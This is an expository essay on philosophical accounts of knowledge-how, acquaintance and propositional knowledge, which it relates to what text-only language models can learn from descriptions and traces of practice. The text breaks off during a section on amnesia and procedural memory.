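# Knowledge-how, acquaintance, and what machines can learn from descriptions alone

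## What is meant by propositional knowledge, and what is a machine trained only on descriptions?

Philosophers commonly sort knowledge into three kinds. Propositional knowledge, or knowledge-that, is knowledge of facts, such as knowing that Ithaca is in New York State. Knowledge-how is knowing how to do something, such as play the piano. Acquaintance is direct awareness of a thing or quality, gained by encountering it. For example, a person becomes acquainted with the taste of coffee by drinking it, not just by reading about it. *Knowledge How*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with this division and presents it as the one taught in introductory courses.

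Philosophers dispute how deep the distinction between these kinds of knowledge goes. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that knowing how to do something is a different kind of thing from knowing facts, and his critics reply that it is knowledge of facts held in a special way. Philosophers also disagree over whether acquaintance, which Bertrand Russell made a technical term, counts as knowledge at all. Language models have recently become a test case for these disputes. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text, and some language models have been trained only on text. If there is knowledge that words cannot convey, such a model should lack it, and one could test whether it does.

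Looking for it takes some preparation, because "words cannot carry it" can mean several things and language models learn from more varied text than the phrase "learning from descriptions" suggests.

### Propositions

A proposition is what a declarative sentence says, which can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* uses a working definition in which propositions are the things people believe, doubt or hope, and different people can share them. They are also the primary bearers of truth and falsity, meaning that sentences and beliefs are true or false because of the propositions they express. Seneca, reporting the Stoics, illustrates the difference between a proposition and a material object. When he sees Cato walking, he sees a body, but when he says "Cato is walking", he states an affirmation about Cato, which is not a material object.

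A proposition is also distinct from the words that express it. Suppose Smith looks out of his window in London and believes that it is raining. Ramirez, in Madrid, believes that it is raining there because of yesterday's weather report, but the sun is out. Both would say "It is raining", but Smith's belief is true and Ramirez's is false, so they believe different propositions. The proposition a sentence expresses can depend on where and when someone says it and what they are pointing at, and a printed page often leaves out all of this information.

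### Content, statement and acquisition

People say of riding a bicycle, or of the smell of a rose, that one "can't put it into words", and they often go straight on to conclude that it isn't knowledge of facts, or that no book could teach it. Three claims about a piece of knowledge run together here:

(a) its content is a proposition;
(b) someone can state it in words;
(c) someone can acquire it from words.

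For the location of Ithaca all three hold. Elsewhere they come apart.

The philosopher Jason Stanley imagines a punch-drunk boxer who cannot explain how he deals with left-handed opponents. The most he can do is go through the motions and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." What he says is true, it might have been false, and he knows it, so he seems to know a proposition and to have stated it. But someone who read his sentence in a book would learn nothing about boxing, because they could not see the movement that "this" refers to. The same is true when an instructor says "This is how it is done" while tying a knot. Claim (b) therefore needs a qualification, because a person may be able to state something only with the help of a demonstration, which someone who has only the text cannot see.

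The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a weakness in Stanley's example. On any one occasion the boxer performs only part of his way of fighting, so "this" may fail to pick out the general way that he knows. The objection is much weaker for the knot, because the demonstration shows more or less the whole method.

Whether knowledge can be put into words can also depend on who is trying to state it. Ball players about to make a catch shift their gaze ahead of the ball in one or more quick jumps while it is in flight, but they believe that they watch it the whole way. A scientist can describe these eye movements, while the players whose catching relies on them would deny making them. A reader who has just learned about the eye movements is unlikely to catch any better, so being able to describe them doesn't mean that reading the description would pass on the skill.

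Claim (a) can hold without claim (c) even where no skill is involved. A witness who saw Mark murder Tina and someone who heard about it from the prosecutor both know that Mark murdered Tina. But the witness knows it in a way that she cannot pass on by telling people, which is why a court wants to hear from her and not from the people she told. Ted Poston pointed out in 2016 that someone who is told that Turin is in northern Italy comes to know it, whereas someone who is told how he could swim still does not know how to swim. A popular argument concludes from this that knowing how to swim is not knowledge of a fact. That conclusion also requires the premise that all knowledge of facts passes from speaker to hearer, which the witness example gives us reason to doubt.

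The fact that someone learned something from words also doesn't show that what they learned is propositional knowledge. In a case Yuri Cath devised for another purpose, a man named Charlie learns to change a light bulb from a book of instructions. An intellectualist, who thinks that knowing how rests on knowing facts, will say that Charlie learned some propositions about bulbs. A follower of Ryle can accept the same story and say that the words gave Charlie an ability, which is distinct from the facts he read.

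The phrase "acquiring something from words" is also ambiguous, and for machines this ambiguity may be the most important. It can mean learning something because the words say so, as Charlie did, or learning it from exposure to examples of writing. Someone who spends a winter reading sonnets will develop an ear for metre, though none of the sonnets states a rule of metre. Testimony, which is learning from what others say or write, covers Charlie's case but not the sonnet reader's. Language models learn in a way closer to the sonnet reader's, whatever the text says.

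### How a language model is trained

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give a compact account of the procedure. Engineers first cut the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. They feed a sequence of tokens into a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. The network returns a probability for each token in the vocabulary, as the candidate to come next:

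P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

A well-trained network gives "be" the highest probability after "To be or not to". The text contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it by hand.

The training program then computes a penalty, called the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program works out which small change to each weight would lower the penalty, adjusts the weights accordingly, and repeats the process with the next batch of text. To write, the finished model picks a likely next token, adds it to the sequence, and starts again from the longer sequence.

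This stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Posttraining then turns it into a chatbot by training it further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked.

Training on the sentence "Ithaca is in New York State" makes some continuations slightly more probable and others slightly less, but the program never files the statement away. The larger version of Olmo 3 has 32 billion weights and processed about 5.5 trillion tokens in pretraining, roughly 170 for every weight (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues 2025, *Olmo 3*), which is too many for the model to be a simple archive. Models do memorise some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner cite evidence that their capacity for this is limited and that they produce text found nowhere in their training data.

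The weights can instead pick up structure that is not stated in the data. The blog post *Can a text-only model ever understand things the way we see?* describes a tiny network trained only on pairs of neighbouring compass directions. Given "north", it must answer "east" or "west" with equal probability. The data includes no mention of a circle or of north being opposite south, but the trained network still represents the four words in the right order around a ring.

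Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, which is to conclude that because a model was pretrained to predict tokens, it can do nothing else. The training objective explains how the model got its weights, but researchers have to test the model to find out what it can do. The warning also applies to enthusiasts, since fluent output does not settle the question either.

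### Descriptions and traces of practice

A description is text about something, such as an encyclopedia article on chess, a swimming manual or a wine review. A trace of practice is text that somebody produced by doing an activity, such as the moves of a game, a working computer program, a proof or one side of a quarrel in a chat room. Training text contains both, and traces make up a substantial part of it.

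Ettinger and colleagues list the sources of the 5.93 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mixture. Web pages make up 76.1 per cent, academic documents 13.6 per cent and computer code from the site GitHub 6.89 per cent. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks, the nearest thing in the list to pure description, supply 0.04 per cent, or about one token for every 160 of code. The developers wanted plenty of code, since they repeated some of it to get about three times as many tokens as they had collected. The web pages include news reports, worked exercises and arguments between strangers.

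Training text also includes records of other practices. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on chess games written as lists of moves. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports that these included only games whose players were rated 1800 or higher, the level of a strong club player. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, contains logs of all discussions on the Ubuntu software project's chat channels since 2004, along with the comments and proposed changes that programmers exchange on GitHub.

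There is some evidence that models draw on the two sorts of text differently. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) put 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones to two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They then estimated how far each of 5 million documents sampled from the training data had raised or lowered the probability of the answer. The answer itself appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger, but for almost none of the mathematical questions. The influential documents for the mathematical questions tended to set out a procedure or apply it to other numbers, and a document that helped with one question about the slope of a line tended to help with others. Code turned up far more often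 than its share of the data would predict.

These estimates rest on several approximations and a small sample of the training text, and the tasks were school exercises. The results still fit the picture of the sonnet reader. The models learned a way of doing something from those documents, whether a document explained the method or only used it.

How much a model can learn from the written traces of a practice depends on the practice. A chess game consists of its moves, so a written record of them is complete. A program is already text. A published proof is complete as a proof but omits the dead ends, and GitHub's discussions are valuable partly because they preserve some of the failed attempts. Swimming a length of front crawl leaves no text behind, so even a very large library contains only what people have said about swimming. A model trained on that library would have only descriptions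 of swimming, whereas it could have complete records of chess games.

### The text-only model as a limiting case

A text-only model is a language model trained without images, sound, robot data or any other non-text input. As of late 2026, the leading systems do not fit that definition. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), for example, was trained on audio, video and images as well as text. The leading models also go through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training adjusts it according to how well they turn out. The report discusses later what these additions contribute. The text-only model is useful because it leaves out non-text input.

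Olmo 3 comes close to the pure case. Its listed pretraining sources are all text, and reinforcement learning begins only after the base model is complete, so researchers can examine the base model by itself. Optical character recognition software turned its academic PDFs into plain text, and Google's Gemini wrote some of the reasoning used in a later stage of training. Systems that can process images therefore prepared a little of what Olmo learned from, though Olmo itself received only tokens. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code adds no images, so a model trained this way can still be text-only. But it does add practice, so "a machine that learned from descriptions" is no longer an accurate name. That name already fit the base model imperfectly, because its training data included code and chat logs.

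When a text-only model succeeds at a task, text was enough for that task, and claim (c) holds at least in the broad sense that includes specimens. A failure is harder to interpret, because a larger model or better-chosen text might have succeeded. People may also care about more than correct answers. The blog post on text-only models asks whether such a model could correctly answer every question about a circle and, if so, whether it would understand the circle as a sighted person does. In the post, an optimist answers yes to both questions and a sceptic answers no to both. A pluralist expects perfect answers reached by a different route, much as mathematicians calculate correctly about four-dimensional spheres that nobody can picture. The post also asks about red, the example philosophers have mostly preferred when arguing about acquaintance, but sets that version aside on the ground that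 it involves consciousness, while reasoning about a circle does not.

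## Is knowing how to do something a matter of knowing facts?

If knowing how to swim consists in knowing facts about swimming, a large enough library might contain everything a swimmer knows. Gilbert Ryle, the Oxford philosopher who set the terms of the modern debate, thought that no collection of facts could amount to knowing how. He attacked what he called the intellectualist legend in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), his presidential address to the Aristotelian Society, and again in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Intellectualism, as philosophers now use the word, is the view that knowing how to do something is, or rests on, knowing facts about how to do it. Anti-intellectualism is the view that knowledge-how is not a kind of knowledge-that (knowledge of facts). According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, philosophers tended for decades to take Ryle's conclusion for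 granted, and most seem to have given little thought to what knowing how is. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson reopened the question in 2001.

### Ryle's arguments

Ryle attacked the idea that an action is intelligent only because the agent first considers a proposition, such as a rule, and then does what it prescribes. He thought that acting intelligently is doing one thing in a certain manner, rather than thinking and then doing. He compared this to a tidy room, which need not contain an extra piece of furniture that makes it tidy.

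Ryle's best-known example is a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, tactical maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and still plays badly. An intellectualist might say that the opponent has only learned the maxims by rote, or that he fails to think of them at the right moment. Ryle answers that a stupid player probably won't recall the right maxim when he needs it, and that even if he does, he may not see that it applies or how to apply it. Ryle also thought that knowing facts was unnecessary for knowing how, since someone with a flair for cooking can cook well without ever having considered a general truth about it.

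His other main argument is a regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs one version of it from three premises:

- Action: whoever does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.
- Intellectualism: knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition.
- Contemplation: to use one's knowledge of a proposition, one must contemplate that proposition.

Suppose that Anna ties a knot. By Action, she uses her knowledge of how to tie it. By Intellectualism, that knowledge is knowledge of some proposition p, and by Contemplation she has to contemplate p. But contemplating p is also an action, so she must know how to do it, which means knowing a further proposition q, which she must contemplate too, and so on without end. Anna would never tie the knot. People do tie knots, so at least one premise is false, and Ryle concluded that it is Intellectualism. He compared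 the regress to a world in which nobody has any money, so nobody can borrow any.

Ryle made a similar argument about reasoning, which he took from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows from the premises. The teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this and adds it to the premises, but still does not see that the conclusion follows. Adding another proposition of this kind does not help either. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference means being able to move from some facts to others, and that another fact cannot supply this ability.

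Stanley answers that a pupil who accepts "p" and "if p then q" but will not conclude "q" has not understood the word "if". This answer relies on the disputed theory that understanding a logical word partly consists in being disposed to draw certain inferences. Williamson, Stanley's co-author, is one of the theory's critics. The answer is also a partial concession to Ryle, because it makes grasping a proposition depend on being able to do something with it.

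### Using knowledge without thinking about it

Most philosophers who reject the regress argument reject Contemplation. In 1975 Carl Ginet pointed out that when he leaves a room he exercises his knowledge that turning the knob and pushing will open the door, and that he does so "quite automatically", without formulating that or any other proposition. So people can act on factual knowledge without stopping to consider it, and the fact that skilled action is fast and unreflective is no evidence that skill involves something other than knowing facts. Stanley and Williamson quote Ginet's passage to make this point in *Skill* (2017). Some scholars think Ryle only wanted to show that knowledge can guide action without prior contemplation.

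Action, the premise that doing something always uses knowledge of how to do it, is also too strong as stated. In Ryle's example, a clown who tumbles on purpose uses knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips does not. If only intentional actions use knowledge-how, the regress stops whenever someone contemplates something without intending to, as people constantly do.

The argument can still survive if a follower of Ryle replaces Contemplation with the claim that knowing a fact is different from knowing how to use it, and that using a fact takes both. Intellectualists reply that using a fact is usually more like a reflex than an action, so it doesn't require further know-how. They also argue that if using factual knowledge always took extra know-how, using know-how should too, and Ryle's own view would lead to a regress.

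Brian Weatherson revived the argument in 2017 by asking about intelligent performances instead of intentional ones. A driver who remembers to check the blind spot when reversing does something intelligent, but she doesn't remember intentionally. Bringing the right piece of knowledge to bear at the right moment can also be intelligent without being intentional, and this is what the stupid chess player cannot do. One intellectualist response is that such a performance manifests know-how only by being evidence of it, as a tree's rings are evidence of its age without being guided by it. That response blocks the regress but doesn't explain much about the chess player. Robert Stalnaker gives a better answer: possessing knowledge already includes being able to use it to guide action. This brings intellectualism close to Ryle's view, which distinguished the "museum-possession" of knowledge from its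 "workshop-possession" and held that only the second was worth much.

### Stanley and Williamson's analysis

Stanley and Williamson started from grammar. Compare these sentences:

- Hannah knows where to find a bicycle.
- Hannah knows what to do in an emergency.
- Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle.

On the standard analysis in linguistics, the sentence "Hannah knows where to find a bicycle" contains an embedded question, "where to find a bicycle." The sentence is true if Hannah knows a proposition that answers the question, for example that she can find a bicycle in the shed. "How to ride a bicycle" looks like the same sort of phrase. If it is also an embedded question, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle when she knows a proposition that answers it.

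That question has several readings. It could ask how one ought to ride or how one could ride, and it could concern people in general or Hannah in particular. When we say that someone has know-how, the relevant question is "How could Hannah herself ride a bicycle?" One answer is enough, since a person with a single pasta recipe knows how to make pasta, however many other recipes there are. So the analysis at this stage is:

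Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if, for some way w, she knows that w is a way for her to ride a bicycle.

For riding a bicycle, w would include turning the handlebars left when the bicycle starts to fall left, which brings the wheels back underneath the rider. Hannah does not have to be able to describe it. She may think of w only as "this" while doing it.

But suppose Hannah has never ridden a bicycle. A friend points to a passing cyclist and says, "That is a way for you to ride a bicycle." The friend is right and Hannah believes her, so Hannah now knows, of that way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. If she got on a bicycle, she would still fall off. Stanley and Williamson therefore add that Hannah must grasp the proposition under a practical mode of presentation.

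A mode of presentation is a way of thinking of something, an idea that goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. In an example from David Kaplan, a man sees a reflection of someone whose trousers are on fire and doesn't realise that he is looking at himself. He believes that the person's trousers are on fire. A moment later he thinks "My trousers are on fire!" and runs for water. Both thoughts are about the same man, but only the second makes him run. Stanley and Williamson suggest that something similar changes when Hannah learns to ride. She already knew of this way of riding as the way the cyclist was riding, and she now knows of it in a manner tied to doing it herself.

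In *Know How* (2011), Stanley defends intellectualism, the view that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact. He writes that reading is not always a way to learn a fact, because description alone cannot give someone certain ways of thinking about a thing. So an intellectualist can hold that what a cyclist knows is a proposition, and also that nobody could learn it from words.

### How much can grammar prove?

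In *Against intellectualism* (2005), Alva Noë argued that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal seriously, since they infer what knowing how to do something is from what it is correct to say about people who know how. English grammar was not shaped by research into skills such as cycling. In their defence, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares reports of belief. "Anna believes that it is raining" relates Anna to a proposition, and treating beliefs as attitudes to propositions also helps to explain what people do, so in that case the grammar and the psychology agree. This seems a fair account of what grammar can contribute, but it leaves grammar as one piece of evidence among several. In *Skill in Epistemology II*, Carlotta Pavese, a leading intellectualist, also says that the best case for the view is not linguistic.

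Ryle also made a linguistic argument. In 1949 he observed that we say a person partly knows how to do something, but never that a person has partial knowledge of a fact. Pavese and others have answered that someone can know in part who came to a party by knowing the names of some of the guests, which is certainly knowledge of facts. One person can also know a better answer to a question than another. On this account, Serena Williams knows how to play tennis better than her opponent Flavia Pennetta because she knows better answers to the question of how one could play. This explains Ryle's observation about English, but it is harder to say whether better answers are what made Williams the better player.

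Other languages further complicate the argument from grammar. French and Italian express knowing how to do something without a word for "how", as in the French *Marie sait nager*, literally "Marie knows to swim". Stanley proposes that the word is there but unspoken. His proposal does not work for Russian, which has a verb, *umet'*, for knowing how to do something. That verb never introduces a question or a that-clause, and a Russian speaker can say without contradiction that John knows how to play the piano (with the ordinary verb for knowing) but does not know how to play it (with *umet'*). Several philosophers have concluded that the English phrase "knows how to" covers two different states.

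Pavese thinks the ambiguity is in whom the question is about. The Russian sentence may mean that John knows how one plays the piano but not how he himself could play it. If so, speakers can still use the ordinary verb to ascribe genuine know-how when the question is about John himself. She also points out that Italian speakers cannot always use the short form. They have to include *come* ("how") to say that Maria knows how to treat her colleagues, which is surely know-how.

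Japanese is more troublesome. Izumi, Tsugita and Mizumoto (2019), in *Knowing How in Japanese*, found that Stanley's analysis does extend to Japanese, but that the Japanese constructions express a different kind of possibility from "how one could". Masaharu Mizumoto then compared the judgements of English and Japanese speakers in *Knowledge-How, Ability, and Linguistic Variance* and found radical differences, with large effect sizes. The results suggest that being able to do something is neither necessary nor sufficient for the knowledge that the Japanese constructions ascribe. An earlier study by the same group retested a sentence about swimming with 77 new respondents and found effect sizes of 0.53 and 0.60 for the gap between English and two Japanese wordings, on a standard scale where 0.5 already counts as large.

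These results challenge a step in Pavese's argument. She extends the English analysis to every language by assuming that a correct translation is true in the same cases as the original. If the nearest Japanese sentence is true of people to whom English speakers would deny know-how, that assumption fails for Japanese. Mizumoto concludes that two debates have been conflated, one about the nature of knowledge-how and the other about whatever state the English words "know how" happen to describe. This supports Noë's suspicion of arguments from English. It doesn't support Ryle, because a language that separates knowing how from being able doesn't favor the view that know-how is an ability.

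### Does the practical mode of presentation bring ability back in?

The analysis depends heavily on the clause about the practical mode of presentation, which many critics have found obscure. John Koethe objected in 2002 that the clause presupposes know-how. If thinking of riding "practically" just means thinking of it as someone who knows how to ride does, then the analysis explains knowing how in terms of itself. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that these modes cannot adequately answer the objection that a person could know any given proposition about swimming and still not know how to swim.

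Stanley has tried to defend intellectualism without practical modes of presentation. "That is how you could ride" might mean how Hannah could ride after training, or how she could ride in her present physical state. Before her lessons she knows only that this is how she could ride after training, which may be why she doesn't know how to ride. Glick has a counterexample to this too. A skilled swimmer loses her memory of how she swims, but her body does not change. She then watches a recording of herself swimming the day before and learns from it how she can swim in her present physical state. She would still sink if someone threw her into a pool. The analysis still fails even when the two meanings of "could" are distinguished, so intellectualists seem to need practical modes of presentation after all.

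Pavese responds by explaining what a practical mode is, using computer programs as the model. Imagine a machine that can add and count but has no operation for multiplying. It can't carry out the instruction "multiply 7 by 6", but it can carry out "start at zero and add 7 six times". Both instructions determine the number 42, much as "the morning star" and "the evening star" both pick out Venus, but only the second breaks the task into steps this machine can perform. Pavese calls that kind of representation a practical sense. Which instructions count as practical depends on the system, since a machine with a basic operation for multiplying could use the short version directly.

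The model also helps explain why cycling manuals fail. "Steer into the fall" is good advice, but a beginner cannot yet carry it out as a single step, and the manual does not break it into steps she can carry out.

Practical senses are clearly less mysterious than the original clause, but it is uncertain whether they answer Koethe. On Pavese's account, anyone who represents a task practically can perform it, because they can perform each part and put the parts together. The smallest parts are basic operations that the system simply carries out. This is a good way to stop Ryle's regress, but Ryle could say that these basic operations are what he meant by know-how. An intellectualist will reply that a basic operation is too simple to count as knowing how to do anything, and that know-how begins when a person has a representation of the whole task that can be right or wrong. This disagreement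 is much smaller than the one Ryle had with his opponents in 1945.

Intellectualists' account of belief has moved in the same direction. The ball players in the previous section sincerely deny making the eye movements their catching depends on, so it is odd to say they know that this is how they catch. Intellectualists can answer with Stalnaker's account, in which to believe something is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. By that standard the players do believe that they catch this way, since they act on that belief in every game. They also have a false belief about the same movements, just as someone can think his neighbour is an honest citizen while believing that the man he saw on the beach, who is in fact that neighbour, is a spy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, intellectualism about know-how may therefore work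 best alongside anti-intellectualism about belief and knowledge in general.

Weakening the notion of belief also helps intellectualists account for animals. People say that a dog knows its owner is coming home, so it does not seem absurd to think that dogs know propositions. Ants, which find their way back to the nest with food, are a harder case. An intellectualist can say that the state that guides an ant differs in kind from human know-how, because ants cannot revise their methods in response to reasons.

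### Is know-how just ability?

If know-how isn't knowledge of facts, the simplest alternative is that it is an ability. Everyday speech suggests this. Suppose a pizza shop hires a courier who says he knows how to ride a bicycle. When the pizza does not arrive, he explains that he is unable to ride a bicycle. His employer can fairly complain that he misled her.

Philosophers often attribute to Ryle the view that knowing how to do something is just being able to do it, though some scholars disagree. The passages that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from *The Concept of Mind* describe more than that ability. A person who knows how to tie a clove hitch can tie one, but she can also correct her own mistakes, imagine tying it, teach it, spot a clumsy movement in someone else's attempt, and work out from a bad knot what went wrong. For Ryle, know-how is a disposition to do all of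 these things as the occasion demands.

The simpler view, that know-how is just the ability to do the thing, faces counterexamples. A pianist who has lost her arms cannot play, but she still seems to know how. A ski instructor may know how to do a jump that she cannot do herself. Defenders of the ability view distinguish a general ability from being able to do something here and now. A pianist on a train without a piano, for example, keeps her general ability to play. This distinction is convincing for the pianist on the train, but somewhat less so for the one who lost her arms. Katherine Hawley's proposal fits the pianist without arms better. On her view, knowing how to do something requires that one would succeed if one tried in suitable circumstances, even if those are not one's actual circumstances. The instructor may be a different case, since she could know how one does the jump without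 knowing how she herself could do it. Pavese finds the same two readings in the Russian sentence. Ryle's richer account also does reasonably well with the pianist who lost her arms, since she can still hear a wrong note, correct a pupil's fingering and play the piece in her head.

People can also be able to do things they do not know how to do. David Carr imagined a beginner on a trampoline who lands a difficult somersault on his first attempt by luck. In surveys, most people agree with Carr that the beginner was able to do the somersault but did not know how. Glick thinks "able" is too generous a word. If a coach asked the beginner which tricks he can already do, he should not list every trick he might land with incredible luck.

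Hawley's example of Susie is harder to dismiss, because Susie's success doesn't depend on a single fluke. Susie wants to annoy Joe and believes that smoking will do it. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but whenever Susie smokes she taps on her cigarette packet without noticing, and the tapping drives him mad. She can annoy Joe any time she tries, but she does not know how to annoy him. In another of Carr's cases, someone makes a series of movements that happens to spell out Gray's *Elegy* in semaphore. He has performed the poem in semaphore, but if he doesn't recognise the movements as semaphore, he does not know how to perform it that way.

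Many philosophers on both sides of the debate hold that knowing how to do something is being able to do it intentionally. Intellectualists use this claim in an argument that does not rely on grammar. Acting intentionally involves a plan, and a plan involves beliefs about the means to one's end. True belief is not enough. Nobody can intentionally win a fair lottery, even with a true belief about which ticket will win, and a person who cuts the right wire by luck has not intentionally defused the bomb. These people seem to lack knowledge that their method will work. So anyone who knows how to do something also knows facts about the means of doing it, and intellectualists argue that the best explanation is that the know-how consists in that knowledge.

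Kieran Setiya's objection concerns very simple actions. Suppose a man has recovered from a paralysing injury but does not believe he has. He tries to clench his fist, and it closes. He clenched it intentionally without believing that he could. Pavese suggests that the man must have given success some probability, and that even a modest degree of confidence can amount to knowledge. That seems strained, since a man who merely hopes his hand will close does not know that it will. Clenching a fist also looks much like one of the basic operations in Pavese's programs, which a person carries out without relying on knowledge of any further means. The argument from intention works better for baking a cake than for clenching a fist. Even for the cake, it shows only that know-how and factual knowledge occur together, and one could be a condition of the other without the two being the same.

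### Know-how that depends on luck

In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that a true and well-justified belief can fail to be knowledge because it is true by luck. If know-how is knowledge of facts, luck should destroy it in the same way. Yuri Cath argues that it does not, using the example of Charlie, who consulted a book to learn how to change a light bulb. The book's disgruntled author filled it with misleading instructions, but the page on light bulbs is accurate by accident. Charlie has good reason to trust the book and what he believes is true, but he seems too lucky to know that this is the way to change a bulb. Cath thinks Charlie still knows how to change one.

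Jack Marley-Payne doubts this, because it sounds almost contradictory to say that someone knows how to change a light bulb but does not know that the first step is to get a new one and unscrew the old one. Stanley answers that we are equally lenient when we say that people know the answers to other questions. Suppose a teacher gives every child in a class a note with the name of a city on it, and one note reads "Vienna". It seems true to say that one of the children knows what the capital of Austria is, even though her belief is right by luck. The example preserves the parallel between "knows how" and "knows what" by suggesting that "knows what" does not always report knowledge in the strict sense either, which weakens the step from know-how to knowledge-that.

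Adam Carter and Duncan Pritchard distinguish two kinds of luck in these cases: intervening luck, where something goes wrong and a second accident puts it right, and environmental luck, where nothing goes wrong but easily could have. They argue that know-how is compatible with environmental luck but not intervening luck, whereas knowledge of facts is compatible with neither. When Carter, Pritchard and Joshua Shepherd put such cases to ordinary people in 2019, the results were mixed. Cath has since suggested that know-how could be knowledge of a proposition, but of a practical kind that is compatible with luck. His example is therefore at best an argument against equating know-how with ordinary factual knowledge, and he has not used it to reject every form of intellectualism.

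### Other accounts

John Bengson and Marc Moffett hold that to know how to do something is to understand a way of doing it. The knower must be acquainted with the way, much as one can be acquainted with Paris, and must have a correct and complete conception of it. For example, making swimming motions is a way to escape an avalanche, but a swimmer from the tropics who knows those motions and has no idea what snow is does not know how to escape an avalanche. Bengson and Moffett still call themselves intellectualists, although on their account what a person knows is a way, not a proposition. One attraction of the view is that it lets know-how come in degrees, as Ryle wanted, because people can know a way more or less well, just as they can Paris.

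Pavese has a grammatical objection and a better philosophical one. The grammatical one is that "Marco knows the capital of Italy" can mean that he is familiar with Rome, but "Marco learned the capital of Italy" can't mean that he became familiar with it. People do learn how to swim, which suggests that knowing how to swim isn't that kind of familiarity. For the philosophical objection, Pavese imagines Miriam, who has been blind from birth, is brilliant with numbers, and masters an algebraic version of the rules of chess without ever having heard of the game. When she gains her sight and sees a chessboard, she finds two ways of matching her rules to the pieces, one of which swaps the king and the queen. She understands both sets of rules perfectly but doesn't know how to play chess until someone tells her which set is right. She seems to have been missing a fact. Bengson and Moffett might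 say that her conception of chess was incomplete until then, but it is hard to see how to complete it without adding that fact.

In their grammatical argument, Stanley and Williamson assume that knowing where, when or what is always a matter of knowing a truth, and extend this to knowing how. Katalin Farkas argued in 2017 that some of those other kinds of knowledge are also practical and do not consist in possessing a truth. An experienced driver who knows when to change gear might be an example. If she is right, showing that "knows how" works like "knows when" does not show that it ascribes knowledge of a fact.

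Joshua Habgood-Coote treats know-how as the capacity to come up with the right answers to the question of how to do something. The answers are propositions, but the person need not have them stored in advance. This fits Ryle's chess player, who has plenty of stored answers but cannot produce the right one for the position in front of him. It also helps with Hubert Dreyfus's old objection that knowledge of facts cannot explain how experts handle situations they have never met. Stanley and Williamson have moved towards a similar view. In *Skill* they describe skill as a disposition to come to know things, so that a skilled player who meets a new position learns what to do. Pavese notes a problem: if skill explains intelligent action and know-how is a separate store of facts, know-how has little left to explain. One remedy she considers is to count know-how as such a disposition too. "Mary knows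 how to deal with kids" may well mean that, whatever the children get up to, Mary will know what to do.

Practicalism reverses the reduction and explains knowing facts in terms of knowing how. Ryle defended part of this view in 1945. He argued that finding out a truth takes skill, because a scientist or historian has to know how to settle questions before she has any results. He also argued that keeping a truth takes skill. His example is a man who once worked out the distance from Oxford to Henley and can still recite it as part of a list. If someone tells him how far a village on the road is from Henley, he cannot say how far the village is from Oxford, and he doesn't notice when other people's estimates are absurd. Ryle thought we would say that the man no longer knows the distance.

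Stephen Hetherington identifies knowledge of a fact with an ability. On his view, a traveller's knowledge that she is in France is her ability to form and justify that belief, say that she is in France, and answer related questions. One worry is that she seems able to do these things *because* she knows where she is, and the knowledge cannot explain the ability if the two are identical. Another comes from a counterpart of the injured pianist, a patient who can no longer speak or move but still knows that he is in France. Hetherington can count the patient's private thoughts as exercises of the ability, just as the pianist still plays in her head.

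On Hetherington's practicalism, a child who reads that Turin is in northern Italy, and so comes to know it, acquires an ability. If he is right, words can pass on some abilities, so the fact that swimming is an ability doesn't explain why words don't teach it.

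## What do amnesia and motor learning show about skill?

The arguments about know-how so far have relied on grammar and imagined swimmers, pianists and chess players. Anti-intellectualists can also point to a real case, a man who got better at a task from day to day, though each day he had forgotten ever trying it.

Memory researchers distinguish two broad kinds of long-term memory. Declarative memory holds facts and events that a person can consciously recall and report, such as a street name or what happened at breakfast. Procedural memory holds the effects of practice, which show in how well people perform, whether or not they remember practising. *Procedural Learning in Individuals with Amnestic Mild Cognitive Impairment and Alzheimer’s Dementia* (2020) traces the usual version of this distinction to the psychologist Larry Squire. Declarative memory relies heavily on the medial temporal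 lobe, a region on the inner side of the brain that includes the hippocampus. Procedural memory seems to rely mainly on deeper structures such as the striatum, and on the cerebellum at the back of the head.

Squire and Neal Cohen borrowed Ryle's vocabulary for this division. In 1980 they reported that amnesic patients could learn to read mirror-reversed words, and their title called the result a dissociation of "knowing how and knowing that".

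### H.M. and the star

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville treated a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy, known to researchers as H.M., by removing much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain. His seizures became rarer, but he could no longer form lasting memories of facts or events. The psychologist Brenda Milner began studying him in 1955. In an abstract for a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2013), she recalled that he could retain information only by constantly repeating it to himself, and lost non-verbal material in about 30 seconds.

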